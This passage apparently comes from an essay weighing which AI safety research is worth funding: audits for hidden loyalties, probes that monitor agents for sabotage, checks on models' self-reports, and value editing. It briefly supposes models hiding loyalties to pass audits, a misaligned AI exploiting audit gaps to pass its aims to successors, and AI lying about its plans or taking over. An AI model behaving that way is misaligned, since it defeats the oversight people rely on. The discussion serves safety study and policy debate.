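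The example shows why this kind of bargain is attractive. Suppose independent auditors get access to the same tools, which are no better at detecting deception than before, and the shift from shared to narrow control falls from 0.03 to 0.01. The research is then worth 1.2 if narrow control is worth 20, and 0 if narrow control is worth −20. The probability of shared control rises from 0.50 to 0.51 instead of falling.

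Independent audits for secret loyalties are therefore among the safest investments, because they protect citizens from whoever controls the AI and make an AI takeover harder. Someone planning a coup would want models that hide their loyalties and pass every audit, and a misaligned AI could use the same weaknesses in the audits to pass its aims on to its successors. Current audit methods may not yet catch a well-hidden loyalty, so the case for audits is partly a case for improving these methods.

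Probes that monitor AI agents for sabotage also look good on most moral views. They take little compute to run, and developers learn little from them about building stronger systems. They can also prevent harm even if no one has determined the model's ultimate goals. People who hold a republican view of freedom would want rules about who sees the alarms, particularly if the same system also monitors what users say.

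Tools for checking what models report about themselves appeal to people with an unusually wide range of moral views. A method that can tell whether an AI is lying about its plans might also help show whether it is lying about being content. *Understand, align, cooperate* makes the broader claim that many of the best ways to protect AI systems would also protect people.

Precise editing of a model's values is the hardest case to judge. It could remove a dangerous aim or a cruel streak, or correct a mistake by the model's makers. It could also give a ruler AI officials who never refuse an order, and it may wrong the models themselves. People who think an AI takeover is close will probably want the editing tools despite these risks. Those who think humanity will probably survive without the tools have good reason to want rules before editing works well. The rules would cover who may edit a model,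 who must be told, and who can reverse the change.
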